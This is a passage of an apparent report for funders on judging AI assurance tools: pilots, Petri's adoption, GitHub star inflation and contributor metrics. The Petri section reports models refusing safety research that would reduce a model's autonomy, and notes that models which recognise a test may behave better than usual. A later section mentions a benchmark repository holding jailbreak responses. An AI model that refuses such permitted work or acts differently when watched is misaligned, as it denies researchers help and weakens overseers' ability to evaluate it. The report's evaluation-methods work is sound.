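| Were the questions clear? | About 70% said yes |
| Was the process useful for ensuring responsible use of AI? | About half said yes |
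| Which sections were particularly hard? | 43% mentioned the risk assessment |

The question about missed risks is the most valuable of these because it compares the new tool with what agencies already had. Respondents could have answered that the tool only duplicated their existing checks, and some did complain of duplication. But the answers are opinions, and nobody gave the same proposals to a second group of officials who used only the old processes. A risk that seems new to a busy official may be one that the agency's security team would have caught a month later.

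The agency also learned little from the pilot about the part of the tool meant for risky projects. Most participants chose simple, low-risk uses, so many assessments ended after the first three sections. Only a handful of participants assessed a system already in production. A favourable survey is therefore weak evidence that the tool would work for, say, a system that helps decide who receives a welfare payment.

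The pilot was much more useful for finding problems with the tool. Under the draft, officials had to rate each risk after allowing for any planned safeguards, which meant judging the danger and the effectiveness of the safeguards at the same time. Participants also said that officials "don't know what they don't know" about AI. The few who reached the legal section found that their lawyers wanted a clearer question before approving anything, and legal advice usually took several weeks.

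In response to the pilot's findings, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) planned to ask about the risk before safeguards, use more objective criteria, clarify the legal review and let agencies fit the tool into their existing processes. It also renamed the tool an "impact assessment tool" to make clear that it adds to existing risk management rather than replacing it. The agency announced the findings in November 2025, a year after the pilot ended, and expected to release the updated tool later that year.

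Singapore's pilot used more realistic systems, but Australia's provides more public evidence about whether what it tested was useful. A funder choosing between the two designs could reasonably combine them by using live applications and outside testers, as Singapore did, and asking about added value, as Australia did.

### A small research pilot

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, for outsiders who assess an organisation's AI system. The framework has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from executives to the people the system affects, a scoring guide with four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a template for the final report.

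The researchers themselves applied the framework to two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private company, which had already shut it down. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their views.

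The interviews turned up problems. The company had started the document project partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and it had not properly consulted the intended users. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people in need but had no way to find out.

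These findings show that the questions can draw out useful information, but not how much the framework adds. People who know that a project failed can easily explain why, and a good interviewer might have heard the same explanation without the framework. The researchers also used the document project to develop the scoring guide and revise the questions, so only the housing project comes close to an independent test. The researchers collected no data on how well either system performed, although the framework is supposed to assess outcomes as well as processes.

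Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory. To test effectiveness properly, they propose a randomised study over several years. Assessors would find problems, help organisations fix them, and check whether the systems improved more than those of organisations using other methods. Few projects could afford such a study, but many tools lack even early evidence. They cite a review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI had no evidence of being usable or effective.

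Adoption may be slow if organisations resist third-party assurance. One expert interviewed, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it, because internal teams know the business and its systems better. This is only one person's opinion, but a framework could pass every technical test and still face that objection.

Neither the Australian nor the Carnegie Mellon pilot would have qualified under Singapore's rules:

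| Rule | Australia | Carnegie Mellon |
|---|---|---|
| Live, or meant to go live | Mostly early ideas | One system shut down, one in testing |
| Technical testing | No, a questionnaire | No, interviews |
| External tester | No, the agencies' own staff | Yes, the researchers who designed the framework |

They can still be worthwhile, since a questionnaire needs a different kind of trial from testing software. The table mainly shows that a funder learns little from being told only that a project "completed a pilot".

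### Petri in use

Petri never had a formal pilot programme, but its public record lets us separate use by its maker, use by outsiders, and evidence that a result changed a decision.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that the tool helps a team doing serious work, because the company could have dropped it at any time. But a tool's developers know how to work around its faults, and Anthropic had reasons to promote a tool it had just released, so a university or regulator can't infer from this how useful Petri would be to them.

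The first announcement of Petri named MATS scholars, Anthropic Fellows and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as early adopters. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the tool was developed as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Only AISI was clearly an outside user, and it had started with a pre-release version.

AISI did a lot of work to adapt Petri to its needs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants inside an AI company. The team found that the open-source version often produced unrealistic conversations, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. A model that notices these flaws may realise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, so the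 team built an extension that imitated the coding assistant Claude Code.

To check the extension, the team asked models to compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one more likely to come from a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the original Petri's transcript over the extension's 74% of the time. When the extension simulated ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the transcripts from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise as tests, partly because the tasks are unusual.

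AISI's criticism seems to have improved the tool for everyone. Petri 2.0's developers adopted Souly and colleagues' distinction between clues from the task and clues from a badly simulated environment, and thanked Souly for discussions. They added a filter for unrealistic behaviour and rewrote many scenarios. Together, these two changes reduced signs that the model suspected a test by a median of 47.3% across the Claude models tested. Petri 3.0 came with an add-on that can use a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. An outside user who reports a serious weakness and keeps using the tool is better evidence of its value than a long list of organisations that once tried it.

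In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would keep the tool independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral. The transfer makes Petri less dependent on one company's priorities, which matters to anyone deciding whether to build on it, but it does not show that more people are using the tool.

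The transfer also changes how to count AISI. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team. AISI was an outside adopter in 2025 but now helps develop the tool, so a funder looking for new outside users in 2027 should not count it again.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits the launch of Inspect, AISI's own evaluation framework, with speeding up the adoption of consistent safety standards around the world, but a launch only makes a tool available. Petri provides more concrete evidence of adoption. It began at an AI company, and its current version is built on the government institute's framework and cannot run without it. However, AISI is involved in both projects, so Petri is not a fully independent adopter of Inspect.

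### Did a result change a decision?

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example when the work would reduce a model's autonomy. These refusals are a practical problem for a company that wants its models to do such research.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, UK AISI found that the refusals had almost disappeared in two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. AISI does not claim that its earlier findings led Anthropic to fix the problem, though they may have. Anthropic could have noticed the refusals itself, or an unrelated change in training could have reduced them. Part of the decline could also come from the tests, which AISI improved and expanded between the two rounds.

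The two rounds of testing are good evidence that AISI kept using its methods, but only suggestive evidence that the first result influenced anyone. A statement from Anthropic that it had changed its training because of AISI's results would mostly settle whether the result had influence.

Confirming that a tool influenced a decision would not show that the decision was good. Anthropic calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment". A tool can also be popular with capable institutions and still be a poor choice for some jobs, as Petri's summaries were for the average audit on AuditBench.

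### Why a successful pilot may lead nowhere

Most pilots use volunteer organisations, which tend to be more interested in the subject and better staffed than others. Even Australia's volunteers said that more urgent work had taken people away because the pilot was not compulsory. An average agency would probably have found the tool harder to fit in. Volunteering can also have the opposite effect, since volunteers may try a new tool only on easy systems and save difficult ones for later.

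Sponsors usually provide some of the resources for a pilot, so an organisation may take part in a test that it wouldn't run alone. If a test takes 80 hours of skilled work and the sponsor provides 60, taking part shows only that the organisation values the test at more than 20 hours of work. It has a reason to continue alone only if it values the test at more than 80. In Singapore's original pilot, the organisers helped to find partners, and their later guidance implies that some firms tested for free. The current programme offers only limited funding and leaves deployers and testers to agree on commercial terms, so a deployer's decision to return is stronger evidence that it values testing than its participation in the original pilot.

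None of the three pilots had a comparison group, although one need not be expensive. A project could give two equally experienced reviewers the same system and the same number of hours, one with the new tool and the other with the organisation's usual methods. It could then measure the tool's benefit as the number of serious faults found only by the reviewer with the tool, minus the number found only by the other. One such comparison would prove little, since one reviewer may be better at the job, but repeating it on ten systems, with the reviewers swapping roles, would give a reasonable first estimate.

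Pilots most often lack a plan for what happens after they end. This is so common in digital health that people in the field call it "pilotitis". Mark Tomlinson and colleagues reported in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013 that about 23 of 36 mobile-health initiatives in Uganda in 2008 and 2009 had never got beyond the pilot stage. Each project may have worked well in a few clinics while a grant paid for the phones, the training and someone to answer questions. A health ministry that wanted to continue a project would have had to find that money itself and connect the software to its own records.

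AI assurance has the same difficulty. At Changi General Hospital, the pilot could be finished without solving the problem of how to continue the automated checks, which would have required either substantial work to integrate them into the hospital's AI platform or extra steps for the platform's users.

Some pilots lead mainly to proposals for more work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the nonprofit MITRE ran exploratory pilots of AI assurance in biomedical research. *NIH AI Assurance Lab Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers lacked standard guidance and often relied on custom tools that were expensive to maintain. It recommends a permanent laboratory to develop guidance, benchmarks and tests with researchers on real cases. This is a reasonable result for an exploratory study, but if the laboratory also begins by producing only lessons learned, its funders should ask which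 researchers have changed their practices.

### What a pilot milestone should fix in advance

The milestone should name the organisation and the system, or at least describe them precisely enough that the team cannot substitute an easier case later. It should also state who will operate the tool. If the project's own engineers do all the work, the pilot may show that the tool finds faults, but not that anyone else can use it. Limiting their help, for example to ten hours after the initial training, would make the pilot a much better test of whether others can use the tool.

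Before the test, the organisation should write down the decision it is about to make, what it would do without the new result, and what result would change its mind. A hospital might write: "We plan to stop checking every summary in September. We will keep checking them if the tool finds errors in more than 2% of cases." This takes about an hour and prevents either side from deciding afterwards that the pilot influenced the decision. It also shows whether the planned test is large enough. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, the hospital would need about 150 cases with no errors, so a test of 100 cases would be too small.

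The milestone should then separate three claims that often end up under the single heading of a "successful pilot":

| Claim | Evidence to require | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial took place | The organisation ran the agreed tests on the agreed system | The organisation |
| Use continued | Its staff ran the tool again at least six months later, without the project's money or staff | The organisation's technical team |
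| A result influenced a decision | The decision differed from the written plan because of the test | The person who made the decision |

A small project can reasonably promise a trial if the organisation has already agreed to take part. It should forecast continued use but not guarantee it, since the partner can lose its budget or replace the system for unrelated reasons. Influence on a decision is even harder to promise, and paying for it would be a mistake. A test that correctly confirms a system is safe may leave the organisation's plans unchanged, and a team paid only when plans change has a reason to exaggerate its findings.

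Funders should budget at the start for a few hours of follow-up, including a phone call to the organisation six months after the pilot, because by then the grant may have ended and the engineers may have moved to other work. If the organisation has stopped using the tool, its reason is worth publishing, since other projects may otherwise make the same mistake. Many organisations will insist on keeping their test results confidential, but most could still agree in advance to disclose whether they kept using the tool and whether it changed their plans.

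## Stars, downloads and other measures of popularity

Funders and maintainers often treat popularity as evidence of usefulness because popularity is easier to check. Anyone can see the star count at the top of a repository page, whereas finding out whether an organisation still uses a tool six months after a pilot requires asking.

### What a star records

A GitHub star means that one account clicked a repository's star button and has not removed the star since. In March 2017, Borges and Valente emailed the latest person to star each of 4,370 very popular repositories and asked why they had done so (*What's in a GitHub Star?*, 2018). Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% wanted to find it again later, and 36.7% were using it or had used it. Many gave more than one reason.

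Nearly two-thirds of these people did not mention using the software. The share could differ for a small research project, since the survey covered only GitHub's most starred repositories, and the answers are almost ten years old.

Even so, 73% of developers in the same survey said they considered stars before using a project or contributing to it.

### Stars and actual use

Koch, Klein and Johns (2024), in *The Fault in Our Stars*, compared stars with downloads for about 926,000 software projects in three programming languages. The distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and can detect nonlinear relationships, was 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and 0.14 for JavaScript. About a quarter of the PHP projects had many downloads but few stars. The researchers suspect that these are mostly small utilities that other software depends on, and that their users never think to star them.

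Downloads are also only a proxy for use, so the team searched the front pages of the 100,000 most popular websites for traces of 58 JavaScript libraries. The number of sites using a library correlated at 0.61 with its stars and 0.63 with its downloads. This is a much better result for stars, but the sample favours large and complex libraries because it includes only those that leave recognisable traces in a browser.

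Even among the 58, some projects with far fewer stars appeared on far more sites. Chart.js, which draws graphs, had 62,604 stars and appeared on 521 sites, while jQuery Migrate, which keeps old code working after an upgrade, had 1,966 stars and appeared on 9,775. A safety project that does similar maintenance work would look minor in a ranking by stars.

Rankings also depend heavily on the choice of measure. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2019) compared six measures across 175,774 JavaScript packages. Of the 1,000 packages with the most dependents, only 51 were also in the top 1,000 on all five other measures, which included downloads and a combined score for GitHub activity.

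AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals on its own, is an extreme case of attention without lasting use. It gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, when demonstrations spread on social media, but its star growth fell sharply within a few months. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one reason was the program's tendency to get stuck in loops and use up the user's credits. By March 2026, AutoGPT had about 9 contributors per 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for LangChain, a toolkit whose stars had grown steadily.

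The closest evidence for AI safety comes from Chu and colleagues' study of 31 benchmarks. A benchmark's star count had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the citation count of its most cited author, but no significant correlation with the quality of its code. As with citations, a funder who ranks benchmarks by stars may partly be ranking their authors by fame.

### What a moderate correlation is worth

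Nobody has measured how closely stars track usefulness among open safety projects. The following example is purely illustrative and assumes a correlation of 0.4.

Star counts are very uneven, so it makes sense to work with their logarithms. Suppose that the log of a project's stars and its usefulness both follow normal distributions, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. For a project that is *s* standard deviations above average in log stars, with a correlation of ρ,

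expected usefulness = ρ*s*, with a remaining spread of √(1 − ρ²).

If *s* is 2 and ρ is 0.4, the project's expected usefulness is 0.8 standard deviations above average, with a spread of √0.84 ≈ 0.92. Average usefulness is 0.8/0.92 ≈ 0.87 spreads below that expectation, so the project has about a 19% chance of being less useful than average.

Suppose a typical project has 100 stars and each standard deviation multiplies the count by five. The project in the example then has 2,500 stars, and there is about a 27% chance that a project with 100 stars is more useful.

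The chance that the 2,500-star project is below average depends on the assumed correlation, falling to about 7% if the correlation is 0.6 and rising to 34% if it is 0.2. Stars are therefore somewhat useful for judging a project one knows nothing else about, but running the software for half an hour would probably provide more information.

### Fake stars

The example assumes that all the stars are genuine, but anyone can buy them. In July 2024 the cheapest seller that He and colleagues found charged $0.10 a star, so 1,000 stars would have cost $100. To estimate the scale of the trade, they built a detector called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

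- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- **Acting in step.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same repositories at about the same time. There must be at least ten such repositories, each with stars from at least half the group within 30 days.

The detector flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars, out of about 326 million. Most of these (4.93 million) came from accounts acting in step.

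A repository with fake stars has not necessarily bought any, because the sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal. He et al. therefore kept only repositories that, in at least one month, gained more than 50 fake stars that made up over half of that month's total. Fake stars also had to exceed 10% of the repository's stars overall. This left 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns, which accounted for 3.81 million of the fake stars. The problem grew quickly in 2024, and in July about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

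No definitive list of fake stars exists to check the detector against, but the detector found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars.

The names of the deleted repositories suggest that most were malicious, posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. In a sample of the remaining repositories that He and colleagues classified, spam and phishing made up the largest group (22.6%), followed by AI and language models (16.6%), which included many startup products and repositories for academic papers. The study has no separate category for AI safety and no evidence that safety projects buy stars.

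Bought stars are also hard to distinguish from those a project gains by going viral. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler detector, which flagged a star if at least two of three things were true: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the repository gained 50 or more stars in the same hour. It flagged 30,655 of AutoGPT's 182,405 stars. Only 4,655 of AutoGPT's stars came from new accounts, so at least 26,000 of the flagged ones must have come from older accounts with empty profiles during busy hours. A viral project will attract many real people who never filled in their profiles, so Zhang and colleagues call the flagged stars anomalous rather than fake. A funder who notices a strange spike should ask the maintainers about it before drawing conclusions.

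Projects can also fake activity on GitHub. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), which classifies abuse on the platform, lists both fake stars and scripts that automatically make trivial updates so that a repository looks active.

### Do bought stars attract users?

He et al. also tested whether fake stars attract real ones. They compared each repository with itself over time, using a statistical model to relate the real stars it gained in a month to the real and fake stars it had gained earlier.

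| A 1% increase in | Real stars the next month | Real stars the month after | Longer-term association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

By these estimates, a repository that doubled its monthly gain of real stars would be expected to gain about 29% more real stars the next month (2^0.364 ≈ 1.29). Doubling its fake stars would be associated with an increase of only about 5%, and repositories with a history of fake stars tended to grow more slowly later.

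The figures do not prove that fake stars cause the later slowdown. As He and colleagues point out, a shortsighted or inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that fewer people like.

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, chose at random which projects received extra stars. In 2023 they selected 100 of 622 new Python packages with public repositories. They asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of them. Compared with the packages left alone, the median star count rose by 19 in the group starred only by acquaintances and by 69 in the group that also received bought stars.

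Neither group gained significantly more downloads at any of five checks over the following months. Forks, pull requests and software releases showed no significant effect either. This suggests that developers who notice a modest star count still look at the software before installing it.

Only 25 packages in the experiment received bought stars, and all the packages were new and obscure. Shen and Sood kept the numbers low for ethical reasons and cannot rule out an effect from a campaign that adds thousands of stars. They also note that AI coding agents may install packages with little human oversight, so a result from 2023 may not apply to software that agents choose.

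Both studies suggest that buying stars is a poor way to gain users, but it may work better on funders. A programmer who installs a bad package will probably notice within the hour, but someone reviewing 80 grant applications may never run any of the software.

### Popular with whom?

Star counts can mislead even if everyone is honest, particularly in AI safety, where many projects serve a small number of specialists. Suppose 50 people in the world audit unreleased AI models and 40 of them star a new auditing tool, while 4,000 of four million web developers star a tool for building chatbots. The chatbot tool has a hundred times as many stars, but it has reached 0.1% of its audience while the auditing tool has reached 80%.

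A few of a tool's users sometimes matter more than all the rest, and star counts don't reflect how they use it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, has less than 1% as many stars as AutoGPT. But if the institute uses Inspect to find a dangerous fault in a model and the developer fixes it before release, the result could affect millions of people who have never heard of the tool.

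Alarming results also tend to attract more attention than reassuring or technical ones. A demonstration that a famous chatbot will threaten its user is easier to share than a correction to the scoring rule of a safety test, although the correction might change which model a hospital buys. If funders reward stars, they give teams a reason to look for shocking examples and spend less time finding out how common the behaviour is.

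Some of a project's audience may not care about safety. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses from successful jailbreaks in a public repository belonging to JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark. The collection can help both researchers who test defences and people looking for attacks that work, and the repository's star count doesn't distinguish between them.

One remedy is to look at who gave the stars. Hao He and colleagues suggest that GitHub could give more weight to stars from active users and from developers who adopt the software. A funder could do a rough check by hand, counting how many of 100 randomly sampled accounts belong to people who test AI systems. Incomplete profiles would limit this check. Even among people who had contributed code to the frameworks in Zhang and colleagues' study, an average of only 39% listed a company.

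It would often be simpler to ask 20 people who audit models which tools they used in the past month. Popularity among experts is a better measure than popularity with the public, but experts follow fashions too, as the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders showed. Asking experts what they last used a tool for, and what they would use instead if it were unavailable, gives more reliable answers than asking whether they rate it highly.

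### One organisation's account of its work

The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety reports that its open source projects have gathered over 200 contributors and more than 20,000 GitHub stars. Most of those stars appear to belong to one repository, the institute's curated list of open source libraries for running machine learning systems. Ecosyste.ms' page for the list, *awesome-production-machine-learning*, showed 19,078 stars in September 2025.

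The list has sections on explainability, fairness, privacy and safety, but it also covers data storage, faster computation and many other engineering topics. It links mainly to other people's software, which can be useful because an engineer might find a suitable monitoring tool in five minutes instead of an afternoon. Starring a list is also a natural use of the button, since half of the people in Borges and Valente's survey were saving something for later. But the number of stars does not show how many people use the institute's own software, or whether any AI system is safer as a result.

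The institute does not claim that it does. It lists the stars alongside more than 30 policy contributions, a newsletter with almost 70,000 readers, and projects that the Linux Foundation now hosts. It also says that EU and UK policy has adopted several of its recommendations. If the policy documents confirm this, it would be a more significant outcome than any number of stars.

The star total also leaves out some of the work most relevant to assurance. NumFOCUS's *Case Study* describes the institute's framework for buying AI systems and a model-explanation tool that grew out of it. To judge that work, a funder could ask for one example of a purchase that the framework changed. A breakdown of the stars by repository would also help, and would take the institute a few minutes.

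### The case for counting stars

Star counts are easy to collect and available early. A tool released three weeks ago will have no citations and probably no dependents, and its first users may not have finished anything with it. If 300 people have starred it, the maintainers at least know that people heard about it and liked the idea.

Reach is also a legitimate goal for some projects. A course on testing AI systems cannot help people who never hear of it, and a project that relies on volunteers must attract attention to recruit them. Stars measure that attention fairly directly, though they do not show that anyone finished the course.

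Some evidence suggests that stars track use better among well-established software. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) found a rank correlation of 0.68 between stars and dependents for a group of JavaScript modules. However, the modules all came from a list of the 100 applications with the most dependents, so the result does not cover the many packages that few people use. The correlation is similar to the 0.61 that Koch and colleagues found for libraries on real websites.

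Stars are most informative for comparing similar projects. If two tools for the same job came out in the same month, and one has 2,000 stars and the other has 30, a newcomer could sensibly try the more popular one first. Comparing the star counts of a jailbreak collection and a library for formal proofs is close to meaningless. A funder with 300 applications could also use stars to find projects worth a closer look, as long as it doesn't reject any project for a low count alone.

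Anyone who relies on star counts should save them regularly, because the history GitHub shows today may differ from what a visitor saw last year. GitHub removes some fake stars, users can withdraw their own, and Shen and Sood note that GitHub's records do not include removed stars.

### Downloads, forks, dependents and named users

The alternatives to stars come closer to actual use in different ways, and each has its own weaknesses.

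| Measure | What it shows | How easy it is to inflate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | Accounts that liked or saved the project | Very easy, from $0.10 each | Whether anyone ran it |
| Downloads | Copies fetched from a package index | Very easy, with a short script | How many people used each copy |
| Forks | Personal copies of the repository | Easy, and some sellers seem to offer them | People who use the software without copying the repository |
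| Dependents | Public software that needs the package | Harder, but possible with spam packages | Private code and tools that people run directly |
| Named users | Particular organisations that use the project | Hard if the organisation confirms it | Users who want to stay anonymous |

**Downloads.** A download means that a computer fetched a copy, which is closer to use than a star is. But automated systems reinstall software constantly. Suppose one team tests every change on three versions of Python and makes 40 changes a day. If each test fetches a fresh copy, the team produces 120 downloads a day, or about 2,600 in a month of 22 working days. A company that keeps its own copy for 500 engineers might produce only one.

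Filters for automatic traffic are easy to evade. In a second experiment, Shen and Sood wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,814 Python packages 100 times. The downloads went into the official logs and passed the filter for known bots, raising the median count by 83 compared with packages left alone. They did not lead to more downloads later. Someone could therefore add thousands of downloads overnight without gaining any real users. A steady number of downloads that rises after each new version is better evidence of real use than a large total, though a patient person could fake that pattern too.

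Sources differ on what forks measure. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) treats them as a measure of code reuse, while Shen and Sood regard them as a sign of derivative work rather than endorsement. People may fork a repository to improve it or only to back it up. Zerouali and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between fork and star counts, so forks add limited information to stars. About 7% of the accounts in the suspected fake-star campaigns that He and colleagues identified divided their activity almost evenly between starring and forking, probably because some merchants sell both. Counting only forks in which someone has since changed the code would be much more informative.

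The number of dependents, meaning other projects that rely on a project's code, is usually the best of the public counts, and it can help identify some projects with inflated popularity. He et al. matched 738 packages to repositories with suspected star campaigns, and 77.5% of them had no dependent repository on GitHub. Dependent counts can also be faked. In 2016 someone wrote a program that generated spam JavaScript packages with huge numbers of dependencies, which raised the dependent and download counts of the packages they listed.

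The importance of the dependents matters as well as their number. A testing library that one major framework needs may be more valuable than one that 50 abandoned student projects need. Centrality, a measure of a package's position in the whole network of dependencies, takes this into account. *Towards Using Package Centrality Trend to Identify Packages in Decline* (2021) followed 19,418 packages and found that centrality rose and fell closely with the number of dependents for 34% of them and with downloads for 22%. Stars and forks moved with centrality about as often as against it. The comparison favours dependents somewhat, because centrality is calculated from dependencies.

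A safety tool can have few dependents even if it is valuable, because auditors may run it directly or in private. Some counts also leave out tools that developers need only while building and testing their own software. Zerouali and colleagues counted only packages needed to install and run other software, and acknowledge that this underestimates the popularity of development tools. An evaluation library could easily be one of these. Before using the count, a funder should check whether other software would be likely to depend on the project.

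A specific statement about a named user, such as "this regulator ran the tool on four models in May", is the most useful of these measures because someone can check it and ask what happened next. A page of company logos is much weaker because one employee may have tried the tool once. Koch and colleagues also warn that self-reported lists of users are incomplete and go out of date. For each user, the project should give the date, version and purpose, and a contact who can confirm them. If a user wants to stay anonymous, the funder could check the claim in confidence and publish only the number of confirmed users.

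## Contributor counts and community size

Contributor counts are better evidence than star counts that outsiders take part in a project, because a contributor has done more for it than someone who stars it. But the count depends heavily on how "contributor" is defined.

### One project, seven counts

Consider an invented project that tests whether AI agents leak private information. Its maintainers could truthfully report any of these numbers:

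| Who counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Members of the project's chat group | 410 |
| Email addresses in the code history | 71 |
| People who have ever had a change accepted | 64 |
| People who answered a user's question in the past year | 22 |
| People who had a change accepted in the past year | 15 |
| People who reviewed someone else's change in the past year | 4 |
| People who can approve and merge changes | 3 |

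The 64 contributors have 71 email addresses because some used both a work account and a personal one. The all-time count cannot fall, so it would still be 64 a year after everyone left. People who answer questions may save the maintainers hours every week, but a tool that reads only the code history does not count them.

The gap can be just as wide in real projects. *Sustainability Forecasting for Apache Incubator Projects* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) identified 21,328 people who had written code or emails for a set of young open source projects, but only 3,123 of them had written code.

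A low count may also reflect how a project records commits. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,121 developers for Django, a web framework, but only 60 for PostgreSQL, a database with nearly twice as many commits. PostgreSQL's small group of committers record other people's patches under their own names, so a simple count misses most of the people who wrote them. Software that matches names to people also makes mistakes. Of the four tools compared in the paper, one merged two different developers, and the other three counted some people twice.

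A project that publishes a contributor count should also state the definition, period and tool it used. About ten months is a reasonable period for deciding whether a contributor is still active. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) uses 42 weeks, because earlier research found that a developer who has not contributed for that long has less than a 10% chance of contributing again.

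### How few people do most of the work

Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2002) studied the Apache web server and found that 15 of its nearly 400 developers had written 88% of the new lines of code. About 3,000 people had reported problems.

*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that core teams can write up to 90% of a project's code. It also states that people who contributed only once made 40% of the commits in one large dataset. That cannot be right, because the dataset had 30,845 contributors and 581,353 commits, so one commit from each contributor would make up only about 5% of the total. The 40% is probably the share of people who contributed only once.

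A project's truck factor is the number of key people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, to put the project in serious trouble. In 2016 Avelino and colleagues estimated it for 133 popular GitHub projects as the size of the smallest group whose departure would leave more than half of the files without a main author. The truck factor was one or two for 65% of the projects. In a later study of 1,932 popular projects, they found that about 16% had at some point lost all their key developers. About 41% of those projects survived because other people took over.

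Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, describe another measure of concentration, the effective team size, from an earlier study of small GitHub projects. If person *i* does a fraction *f*ᵢ of the work, the effective size is

*n* = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *f*ᵢ log₂ *f*ᵢ.

Fifteen people who share the work equally have an effective size of 15. Suppose instead that the 15 people active in the invented project made 200 commits last year, with the three maintainers making 120, 50 and 18 and the other 12 people making one each. Then *H* is about 1.71 and the effective size is only 3.3. Another 12 people with one commit each would raise the contributor count from 15 to 27, but the effective size only to about 4.4.

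The earlier study also found that small teams were more productive when a few people did most of the work. Relying on a few people makes a project fragile, but it isn't a sign that the team works badly.

### Do larger teams produce more per person?

Two groups of researchers at ETH Zurich studied how output changes with the number of contributors, which matters to a funder who pays for community building. One group found that twice as many contributors do more than twice as much work, and the other found that they do less than twice as much.

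Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, divided the histories of 164 open source projects into five-day windows. For each window they counted the active developers, *c*, and their commits, *R*, and fitted the relationship

*R* ∝ *c*^β.

The average β was about 4/3, so doubling the number of active developers was associated with 2^(4/3) ≈ 2.5 times the output. Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that commits prompt further commits, for example when a new feature needs debugging. The other is that a few developers produce far more than the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers with more than *r* commits falls as 1/*r*^μ, with μ below 1, total output from *c* developers grows as *c*^(1/μ).

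On the second explanation, recruiting helps mainly when it happens to find an exceptional developer, and the typical recruit adds little. This explanation seems incomplete, though. For the Apache web server, μ was about 0.92, which predicts an exponent of 1.09, but the measured exponent was 1.5. The short windows may also exaggerate the effect, because more people contribute and each works harder as a release approaches.

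A group around Ingo Scholtes then studied 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each. The researchers counted everyone who had committed code in the past 295 days as a team member, whether or not they were active that week. Maillart and Sornette report that weekly commits per team member in this study fell roughly as *s*^−0.75, where *s* is team size. A team twice as large therefore made 41% fewer commits per member and only about 19% more in total. Much of this decline depends on how the team is defined. Commits per developer active that week fell with an exponent of −0.24, or 15% for each doubling.

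Maillart and Sornette replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of project, since most of their own had fewer than 50 contributors. They also argued that averages are misleading when a handful of people do most of the work. Gut and Goldman tested the first argument by applying both methods to both sets of projects:

| Method | Projects | Output per person rose with team size |
|---|---|---|
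| Sornette's | Sornette's | 147 of 148 |
| Sornette's | Scholtes's | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | Sornette's | 29 of 159 |
| Scholtes's | Scholtes's | 0 of 58 |

The choice of method clearly mattered more than the choice of projects, and Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette's group appears to have discarded every slope that did not differ from zero at p < 0.01, which removed many of the smallest ones. Restoring those slopes raised the number of projects with decreasing output per person from 4 to 30. Scholtes's group included the first days of each project, when a lone developer may upload months of earlier work, making a tiny team look extremely productive. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of projects with increasing output per person from 29 to 76. Correcting both biases and using all the projects halved the disagreement but left a gap of 49 percentage points.

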